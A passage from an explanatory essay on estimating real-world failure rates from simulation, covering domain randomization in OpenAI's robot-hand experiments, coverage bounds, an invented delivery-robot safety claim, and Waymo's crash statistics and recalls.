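OpenAI's results strongly support randomization as a training method. When trained with all the randomizations, the robot hand completed a median of 13 consecutive rotations before it dropped the block or ran out of time, compared with 0 when trained with none. In the 2019 work, a camera network trained without randomization misjudged the cube's orientation by 4 degrees in simulation and 129 degrees in reality. With randomization, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

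The same experiments are poor support for using the simulated results as estimates of real ones. Each attempt ended at the first failure or after 50 successes. If every rotation fails with the same probability q, the average number of successes is

(1 − q) + (1 − q)² + … + (1 − q)⁵⁰,

which gives the failure rate per rotation implied by each reported average:

| Policy | Average successes, simulated | Average successes, real | Implied failure rate, simulated | Implied failure rate, real | Ratio |
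|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 policy | 43.4 | 18.8 | 0.57% | 4.6% | 8 |
| Same policy, tested again in 2019 | 33.8 | 4.0 | 1.6% | 20% | 12 |
| New policy, fixed ranges | 42.5 | 2.7 | 0.65% | 27% | 42 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, same training time | 40.5 | 13.3 | 0.85% | 6.8% | 8 |
| New policy, automatic ranges, longest training | 46.7 | 32.0 | 0.27% | 1.9% | 7 |

The ratios are rough, because each real average comes from ten attempts and the failure rate probably wasn't constant. Even so, the real rate was at least several times the simulated one in every row. The second row also shows that a real failure rate can rise when the machine changes. Akkaya and colleagues had modified the hand and the simulator since 2018, and they presume this is why the old policy did so much worse.

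In the third and fourth rows, the policy trained with fixed ranges did slightly better than the other policy in simulation but much worse on the real hand. All the simulated tests in 2019 used the old fixed ranges, the same settings that policy had trained on.

The team then moved on to a Rubik's cube. The best policy completed a sequence of 26 face turns in two of ten real attempts and reached the halfway point in six. Those attempts used a cube with built-in sensors that measured its face angles. With cameras alone, the hand never finished the sequence and reached the halfway point twice.

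The survey *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) credits domain randomization with reducing the need for painstaking calibration. This helps with training, but a developer who skips calibration has less evidence about where in the simulated range the real machine lies, and a bound on the real failure rate depends on that evidence.

### The average over the range and the worst setting in it

Suppose the delivery-robot company draws each of its million crossings from a wide range of settings and again sees 100 failures, an average rate of 0.0001. All 100 could come from one corner of the range, where the grip is poor, the camera is slow and drivers brake late. If each of these three is in the worst tenth of its range, the corner makes up 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001 of all settings. A 10% failure rate there and none elsewhere gives

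0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001.

The average failure rate is the same whether the company's real streets fall in that corner of the simulated range or elsewhere in it. In that corner, the robot fails in one crossing in ten, a thousand times the average rate, and elsewhere it never fails.

More generally, if settings like the real one make up a share ν of the range, the real rate can be as high as the average divided by ν. This is the density-ratio bound from earlier with R = 1/ν, and the company doesn't know ν. What it can say, if the real world is one of the settings, is that

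p_real ≤ the highest failure rate at any setting in the range.

The company would find this corner by sorting its 100 failures by setting. A corner defined by the worst tenth of each of six parameters would be much harder to find, because only about one of the million crossings would fall there.

The average can also be too pessimistic, since it depends on how wide a range the developer chose. In the 2019 work, a camera network trained over a narrow range had an orientation error of 5.0 degrees in simulation and 8.9 degrees in reality. With a much wider range, the simulated error rose to 15.8 degrees because the images were harder, while the real error fell to 7.5 degrees.

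Training and evaluation therefore need different ranges. Training on a wide range makes the policy more robust, but the failure rate at the range's worst setting may be too high to give a useful bound. Varying the robot's mass by 50% may help in training, but the company should weigh the robot before computing a bound.

A narrow range can exclude reality, and even a small gap can matter. *SPiDR* (2025) gives an example in which every simulator can be made arbitrarily close to the real world, yet the trained policy still breaks a safety limit. The policy prefers an action that earns more reward and stays within the limit in simulation. In reality, that action leads to a state that counts toward the limit just often enough to exceed it. A safety margin larger than the mismatch would prevent this, but the developer would have to know the size of the mismatch, as with α in the additive bound.

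### Effects that no setting represents

Reality can fall outside the simulated range in two ways. First, a parameter's real value may lie beyond its limits, such as when wet leaves give 40% of normal grip but the simulator varies grip between 70% and 130%. Widening the range can fix this. Second, the simulator may have no parameter for the effect. For example, a robot's wheel can drop into a drain grating, but if the simulated road is smooth, no combination of grip, mass and slope will trap the wheel, so widening those ranges doesn't help.

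The robot hand had several problems of the second kind. Sometimes it got stuck because an edge of the block caught in a screw hole that was missing from the simulation. The simulator also treated all contact as rigid, although real fingertips deform. When Andrychowicz and colleagues tried a sphere, the hand managed only a few rotations in a row. They suggest this may be because they had not varied anything related to rolling, or because a rolling object is more sensitive to flaws such as screw holes.

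Varying many parameters doesn't show that the simulator covers such effects, because each parameter represents something the engineers had already thought of and written into the equations. A simulator with 300 varied parameters and one with three can both lack the drain grating, and a million passes would look the same in either. More parameters help if one of them happens to represent the missing effect, but the company can't tell from the number of parameters whether one does.

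The best counterargument is that random disturbances can stand in for unknown effects. When Andrychowicz and colleagues trained a policy without the random forces, delays and similar additions, the median number of real rotations fell from 13 to 2. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (2026) cites a study in which simply injecting random forces was competitive with adapting the policy online, even though the simulator didn't match the real system. The Rubik's cube policy could still make several moves when the researchers put a rubber glove on the hand or tied some of its fingers together, conditions that weren't in its training.

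This is good evidence that training with disturbances makes policies more robust, but it doesn't give a failure rate for the missing effect. A robot that copes with small random pushes may still be unable to free its wheel from a grating. In the puck-pushing experiment described earlier, Wagenmaker and colleagues assume that no simulator setting matches the real system, and they think domain randomization is unlikely to succeed in that case.

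### When randomized training transfers

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021) analyze when domain randomization should succeed in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*. They treat the simulator as a set of M possible worlds, each with its own physics, and assume that the real world is one of them. Training returns the policy with the best average score over the set. Their theorems put an upper limit on how much lower this policy scores in the real world than the best possible policy for that world.

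Suppose some policy loses at most C in each of the M worlds. The trained policy has the lowest average loss, so its average is also at most C, and its total loss across the worlds is at most M · C. No loss can be negative, so its loss in the real world can't exceed that total. This is also why the factor was 1,000 in the corner example.

Chen and colleagues then construct such a policy. It needs a memory, because it uses its early steps to learn which world it is in and adapts to what it finds. Over a run of H steps, the trained policy's loss is at most a constant times

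D · √(M³ · H · ln(MH)),

where D limits the average time that a suitable policy needs to get from any state to any other. The loss grows more slowly than H, so the loss per step shrinks as runs get longer. If the worlds are clearly distinguishable, the bound grows even more slowly.

OpenAI's results with a robot hand fit this account. Policies with memory reached a median of 13 rotations on the real hand, while policies without memory reached 3.5 or fewer. After a policy had handled a simulated block for five seconds, its memory was enough to predict whether the block was larger or smaller than average in 80% of cases.

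The theorem is much less useful for a failure rate. With 100 possible worlds, D = 10, the delivery robot's 50-step crossing and the unstated constant set to 1, the bound is about 206,000, while the largest possible loss is 50. The bound falls below the largest possible loss only for runs of more than about 2.6 billion steps, or eight years at ten steps a second. The theorem therefore can't certify performance on a short task. This isn't evidence that randomization works badly, because the theorem, like the domain adaptation bounds, has to cover the least favourable case.

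The requirement that D be finite is a more serious obstacle. It means the robot can always get back to any state, so no mistake is permanent. Chen and colleagues consider this natural for tasks such as moving a robot arm, but a robot cannot undo a collision with a cyclist. They also prove that without this condition the loss can grow in proportion to H, the worst possible order.

The loss is also relative to the best policy for the real world, which may itself fail. If every policy fails in 1% of crossings because some drivers run red lights, a policy with zero loss still has a failure rate of 1%.

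Real parameters such as friction vary continuously, so there are infinitely many possible worlds. The theorem for this case replaces M with 1/ν, where ν is the chance that a random setting is close to the real one. It also requires scores to change gradually near the real setting. The survey *World Models* (2026) calls these coverage conditions mild. They may be mild mathematically, but whether the simulator covers reality is the main question for a company trying to justify a failure rate.

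### Testing whether reality is inside the range

The company can send the same commands to the robot and the simulator, then search for settings that make the simulated motion match. When Akkaya and colleagues did this with the robot hand, the joint positions visibly differed. In the 2018 simulator, the two end joints of each finger moved by about the same amount, while on the real hand one bent before the other. They added a tendon and pulleys to the simulated fingers and calibrated again, which improved performance significantly. The comparison showed that the simulator lacked part of the hand's structure, which they might never have discovered by varying the old parameters more widely.

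Other methods fit the whole range instead of a single setting. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* describes SimOpt, which updates the range from real runs, and DROPO, which fits it to a small set of recorded data. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) argues that Chen and colleagues' bound grows steeply with the number of candidate simulators partly because uniform randomization ignores real data. It examines whether a fitted range converges to the real physics as the data grow. If no setting matches reality, though, more data can only bring the fit to the closest available setting.

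A good fit can also hide a missing effect. Suppose the real delivery robot's brakes take 0.1 seconds to respond and then slow it at 2 m/s². The simulator has no parameter for the delay and varies only the deceleration, between 1 and 3 m/s²:

| Speed | Real stopping distance | Simulated deceleration that matches it |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 1.20 m | 1.67 m/s² |
| 1 m/s | 0.35 m | 1.43 m/s² |

Both fitted values are well inside the range, but no single value works at both speeds. A simulator fitted at 2 m/s predicts a stopping distance of 0.30 m at 1 m/s, which is 5 cm too short, so a robot that plans to stop 3 cm from the kerb would roll over the edge. Randomizing the deceleration may not protect a policy with memory either. In every simulator the deceleration is the same at all speeds, so the policy can learn to measure it at 2 m/s and rely on that value at 1 m/s.

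Fitting the simulator at several speeds and loads and on several surfaces is therefore a much better test than fitting it closely in one condition. If the fitted value changes between conditions, the simulator is probably missing something. If it stays constant, the simulator can reproduce the motion in the conditions the company tried.

The company can check whether real trajectories are typical of the simulated range. It replays each real crossing in 99 simulators with randomly drawn settings and compares a summary, such as how far the robot drifts sideways. If the real world were a random draw from the range, its drift would exceed all 99 simulated ones in only one of every 100 crossings on average. If real values repeatedly lie beyond every simulated one, the range leaves something out.

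Passing this test is weaker evidence, partly because a wider simulated range makes it easier to pass. With enough variation in grip and motor strength, almost any drift looks typical. Each summary can also look typical on its own even when the simulator could not produce the combination, as with the two stopping distances.

The bound on the real failure rate is the highest failure rate anywhere in the simulated range, so the company has to search for the setting that produces it. The automatic schedule of Akkaya and colleagues does a little of this by testing the policy with one parameter at its limit. It could still miss failures that happen only when poor grip and a slow camera occur together.

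A full grid of ten parameters with three levels each takes about 177 million failure-free runs, 3,000 per setting, to bound the failure rate below 0.001 at every setting. Unlike in the example of the 20 policies, no correction for the number of settings is necessary, because the company reports the highest bound, which is at least as high as the bound for the real setting, whichever that is. A search that concentrates on bad regions would take fewer runs, but it can miss a narrow one. The grid can miss one too if the failure rate changes sharply between its points.

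If the robot passes, the company has a bound for every crossing in which the real world behaves like one of the tested settings. As in the density-ratio bound, the company then has to add m, the share of crossings that the simulator can't represent:

p_real ≤ highest rate in the range + m.

The worst-setting search can make the first term small with simulation alone, but only real data can limit m. Even if all 500 of the company's real crossings look typical, and the check would have detected every missing effect, those crossings limit m only to about 0.006, which is no better than the bound the company already had. Recordings from a closed track are cheaper, but they help only if the track has the same gratings, kerbs and drivers as the street.

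## Stating the claim and checking it against deployment records

Once the delivery robot is in service, the company can test its claim against the record of each street crossing, but only if it worded the claim so that those records could contradict it.

### Writing a claim that can fail

Suppose the company in the invented example advertises that "in a million tests, our robot was 99.99% safe". This weak version of the claim agrees with the simulated results, but no street record could contradict it, because the company hasn't specified the software, the streets or what it means by "safe". Customers will also read it as a claim about real streets, which assumes that the discrepancy between simulated and real failure rates is zero.

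A strong version covers seven points:

| Part of the claim | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Policy version | Version 3.2, with no changes since the final tests |
| Operational design domain | Side streets with a 30 km/h limit in one named town, from 7 a.m. to 9 p.m., without snow or ice |
| Failure | The robot touches a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian, or forces one to swerve or to brake at 4 m/s² or more. Staff check video of every crossing |
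| Simulated failure rate | 100 failures in a million fresh crossings, or 0.0001, with a 95% upper confidence bound of 0.00012 |
| Discrepancy | The forecast assumes zero. The only real evidence is 500 crossings without a failure, which limit the real rate to 0.006 |
| Assumptions | Parked vans and unsignalled turns are as common as in the simulator, and real drivers react as the simulated ones do |
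| Grounds for withdrawal | The whole 95% interval for the street rate lies above 0.00012, a failure occurs in a situation the simulator can't produce, or the policy changes |

A town deciding whether to admit the robot should rely on the 0.006 figure. The forecast of 0.00012 is still worth publishing because street data can refute it.

A failure in deployment that the simulator can't produce is a reason to withdraw the claim, even if the overall failure rate is low. If a wheel gets stuck in a drain grating, the company learns that its simulator lacks gratings, and it can't tell what else is missing.

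The company should also fix its review dates in advance. If it recalculates the interval every week, chance alone will eventually push the interval above a correct forecast. The betting intervals described earlier avoid this problem because they are valid at every point in the series.

### The claim after 300,000 crossings

Suppose version 3.2 makes 300,000 real crossings and fails 45 times, so its estimated failure rate is 0.00015. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events, gives a 95% interval of 32.8 to 60.2 for the expected number of failures. Dividing by 300,000 gives an interval of about 0.00011 to 0.00020 for the real failure rate.

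The forecast of 0.00012 lies inside that interval, so the record doesn't refute it. If the real rate were exactly 0.00012, the company would expect 36 failures and would see 45 or more about 8% of the time. But the record doesn't confirm the forecast, because it is also consistent with a rate of 0.0002. If failures continued at the same pace, the interval would exclude 0.00012 after about 600,000 crossings and 90 failures. The data are enough to show that the company met its target of one failure in a thousand crossings, because even the upper end of the interval is a fifth of that rate.

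Sorting the failures by situation can reveal more than the total. The simulator predicted 30 failures in 300,000 crossings, 15 behind parked vans and 15 involving cars that turn without signalling. Suppose 30 of the 45 real failures happened behind vans. If the simulator were right about vans, the chance of seeing that many would be under 0.1%, so the company has to correct this part of its model even though the total is inconclusive. Suppose the video shows that vans blocked the view in 6,000 crossings, or 2% instead of the simulated 1%. The robot then failed in 0.5% of those crossings, as predicted, and the error was in how often vans block the view. Correcting that frequency raises the forecast to 0.00015 failures per crossing. This matches the record, but the company used the record to make the correction, so only new crossings can test the forecast.

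The result also depends on finding all the failures. If the staff who check the video notice only two-thirds of them, the real rate is about 0.00023, with an interval of roughly 0.00016 to 0.00030, and the forecast is wrong.

### Waymo's simulated contacts

The most detailed public records come from Waymo, the Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in several US cities. Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020), in *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, list every contact with another road user or object during 6.1 million miles of automated driving around Phoenix. For all but 65,000 of those miles, a trained driver sat at the wheel and could take over. A takeover hides what the software would have done next, so the researchers simulated it:

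1. Start the software from the car's recorded position and speed at the takeover, give it the recorded sensor data, and simulate the next few seconds.
2. Check whether the simulated car overlaps with the recorded path of any other road user.
3. If it does, replace that road user's recorded path with the output of a model of how people react to danger, since a real driver might have braked for the simulated car.
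4. If the two still touch, estimate the severity from the speed and angle of impact.

There were 47 contacts in total, 18 actual and 29 simulated. Two of the 29 were real contacts that would have been worse, according to the simulation, if the driver had not taken over. Eight of the 47 were severe enough to set off an airbag in one of the vehicles, and five of those eight were simulated.

This is a more realistic use of simulation than a fully synthetic test, because everything up to the takeover really happened. The weak point is the model of human reactions, which gives one fixed response to each situation, although Schwall and colleagues note that reaction times vary enough between people to decide whether a crash happens. Contacts the simulator misses could matter more here than contacts it wrongly predicts. It showed no contact after more than 99.9% of takeovers and contact after 27,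 which implies more than 27,000 takeovers. If it was wrong about just one in a thousand of the takeovers it showed as safe, the true number of contacts would be about double.

*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), cited in *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), describes simulations of 72 fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in which Waymo's software replaced the human drivers one at a time. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the driver who had to react.

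The first result is roughly what one would expect, since software that keeps to the speed limit and stops at red lights doesn't create most of these conflicts. The second comes from a harder test. Like any list of hard scenarios, the sample can't give a crash rate. It also leaves out situations that people handle easily but the software doesn't, because people had crashed in every case.

### The release criteria

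*Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) lists twelve criteria, ranging from cybersecurity to compliance with traffic rules, that Waymo uses to decide whether to release new software. The fifth is predicted collision risk. Waymo predicts the number of collisions per million miles at each level of severity and compares it with a human benchmark. The prediction combines real collisions and near-collisions with others that Waymo simulated from real events, as in the 2020 study, so it isn't a purely simulated failure rate.

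Favarò and colleagues give no numerical targets for this or any other criterion. They also say that no one can currently combine all the sources of risk into a single number. Senior staff weigh the twelve results together, and no criterion automatically outranks the others. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, which makes it harder to adjust them to fit a result.

Approval also covers how the release happens. Waymo introduces new software gradually, limits the total mileage and divides it between cities. Extra monitoring during the first stage helps show whether the cars perform as predicted. The delivery-robot company planned the same comparison in its strong claim, but Waymo makes it internally.

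### Observed crash rates

Waymo does publish what happened afterwards. Its safety page covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and compares them with police-reported crashes on similar streets, leaving out freeways:

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark, per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or worse | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
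| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |

The figures for serious injuries imply that Waymo had three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. With a Poisson interval, the method Waymo uses for its crash rates, three crashes are consistent with an expected number of up to about 8.8. If the benchmark is right, the reduction is therefore probably at least 85%.

The latest peer-reviewed version, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covers 56.7 million miles. It reports 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at intersections, the same reduction as on the current page.

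Researchers outside the company have also found a large benefit. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from an American road-safety institute, compares about 50 million driverless miles with human driving in the same places. Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes, close to the company's own figure. They had 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police, but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The two studies cover different periods and adjust the human rates differently, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the definition of a crash. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an insurance study of 25.3 million miles that found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers.

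These records support the claim that the cars crash less than people do. They provide little evidence of the simulator's accuracy, because no developer appears to have published a crash rate predicted before deployment alongside the rate observed for the same release on the same roads. Cruise, a former competitor, compared the crash rate of its first million miles with that of human ride-hail drivers, according to *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024), but it also made this comparison after the fact. IIHS found that companies other than Waymo don't publish their driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate those companies' observed crash rates.

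In Phoenix, the eight airbag-level contacts in the 2020 study, real and simulated, come to 1.3 per million miles. The observed driverless rate there up to June 2026 is 0.30. The comparison is rough, but even the lower end of the 95% interval for the study's rate, about 0.6, is twice the observed rate. The simulation may have overestimated the risk, but Waymo has also had years to improve its software, and its cars now drive on different streets. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing a prediction for a particular release with that release's own record.

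### Failures on the road

A failure rate that counts only crashes leaves out dangerous mistakes that happen to end without one. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, report that by January 2026 the school district in Austin, Texas, had counted about two dozen cases of Waymo cars driving past school buses that had stopped for children. None of these cases involved a collision.

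Waymo recalled the software in December 2025. In its filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo ties the fault to versions released on or after 20 August 2025 and before 5 November (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*). The problem may be older, since *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports nine similar violations in Atlanta since May 2025.

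Violations continued after Waymo finished installing the correction on 17 November. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more by late January. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a query into 2,895 vehicles in November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a blog post that quotes the filing, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after the correction.

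This doesn't show that the correction made things worse. The faulty versions were current for only 11 weeks, and Waymo's fleet has been driving more miles since. To calculate the failure rate before and after the correction, an outsider would need the number of incidents and the number of stopped buses the cars met in each period. Bot Mutiny says the total number of incidents is hidden, and Waymo has said only that its cars meet thousands of school buses a week.

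One of the violations had a cause that testing the software alone would miss. On 12 January 2026 a car stopped for a bus and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), summarising federal investigators' findings. Five other vehicles passed the bus too. To estimate how often such errors lead to violations, a simulation would have to include the assistants and their mistakes.

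Two more recalls followed in 2026. Waymo reports in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* that an empty car entered a flooded section of a 40 mph road on 20 April. According to the documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The car could therefore detect the water but didn't respond to it correctly. A simulator that drew the water but didn't model its depth could have counted such a crossing as a success. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because, according to NHTSA, its software could let them enter freeway construction zones that were closed to traffic.

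The recall documents show what the cars did and how many had the software, but not whether Waymo's simulator lacked flooded roads, closed construction zones and stopped buses, whether it modelled them wrongly, or whether engineers saw the faults in simulation but underestimated the risk. Waymo met the Austin school district in December to review data collection on "various light patterns and conditions", which suggests, but doesn't prove, that its earlier data on bus signals were incomplete.

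Companies can also cite simulations after an incident. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica, California, hit a child who had run into the road near a school, leaving her with minor injuries. Blad quotes the company's statement that the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that according to its model an attentive human would have hit her at about 14 mph. NHTSA is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools at drop-off time, which includes whether 17 mph was appropriate. The company's comparison can't settle that question because it takes the approach speed as given.

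### Software updates and new cities

The delivery-robot company's claim is about version 3.2 in one town, so a new version or a new town reopens it. Some of the evidence carries over:

| Evidence | After a software update | In a new city |
|---|---|---|
| How often each situation occurs | Still valid, unless people react differently to the new behaviour | Needs a new count |
| Stopping distances and camera range | Still valid if the hardware and its control software are the same | Still valid on similar surfaces and in similar weather |
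| Simulated crossings | The company has to rerun them | The company can reweight them if the simulator covers the local situations |
| Real failures | Relevant only if the new version fails for the same reasons | Relevant for each kind of situation, if local drivers behave alike |

Favarò and colleagues say that Waymo also combines tests of the new software with data from earlier releases that "remain behaviorally relevant", and that its confidence in a prediction depends on which kind of data it used. Someone still has to judge which data remain relevant, and the school-bus recall shows how hard this can be. Months of driving without complaints before 20 August would have been poor evidence about the version released that day.

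Favarò and colleagues point out that a new city can change the rate even if the software stays the same, for instance because it gets more rain. Waymo's cars had 0.56 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 0.86 in Los Angeles. The Phoenix record alone would give a 95% interval of about 0.42 to 0.74, so a company that had applied it to Los Angeles would have underestimated the crash rate there. The software also changed over the period, so the change of city may not explain the whole difference.

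If the delivery-robot company kept its failures sorted by situation, it can make a better forecast for the next town. In the first town, the robot failed in 0.5% of crossings where a van blocked the view and in about 0.005% of the rest. Suppose a camera at the kerb shows that vans block the view in 5% of crossings in the new town. The forecast is then

0.05 × 0.005 + 0.95 × 0.00005 ≈ 0.0003,

twice the rate in the first town. The company can publish that number before the first robot arrives, with the assumption that drivers there brake as late as they do at home.
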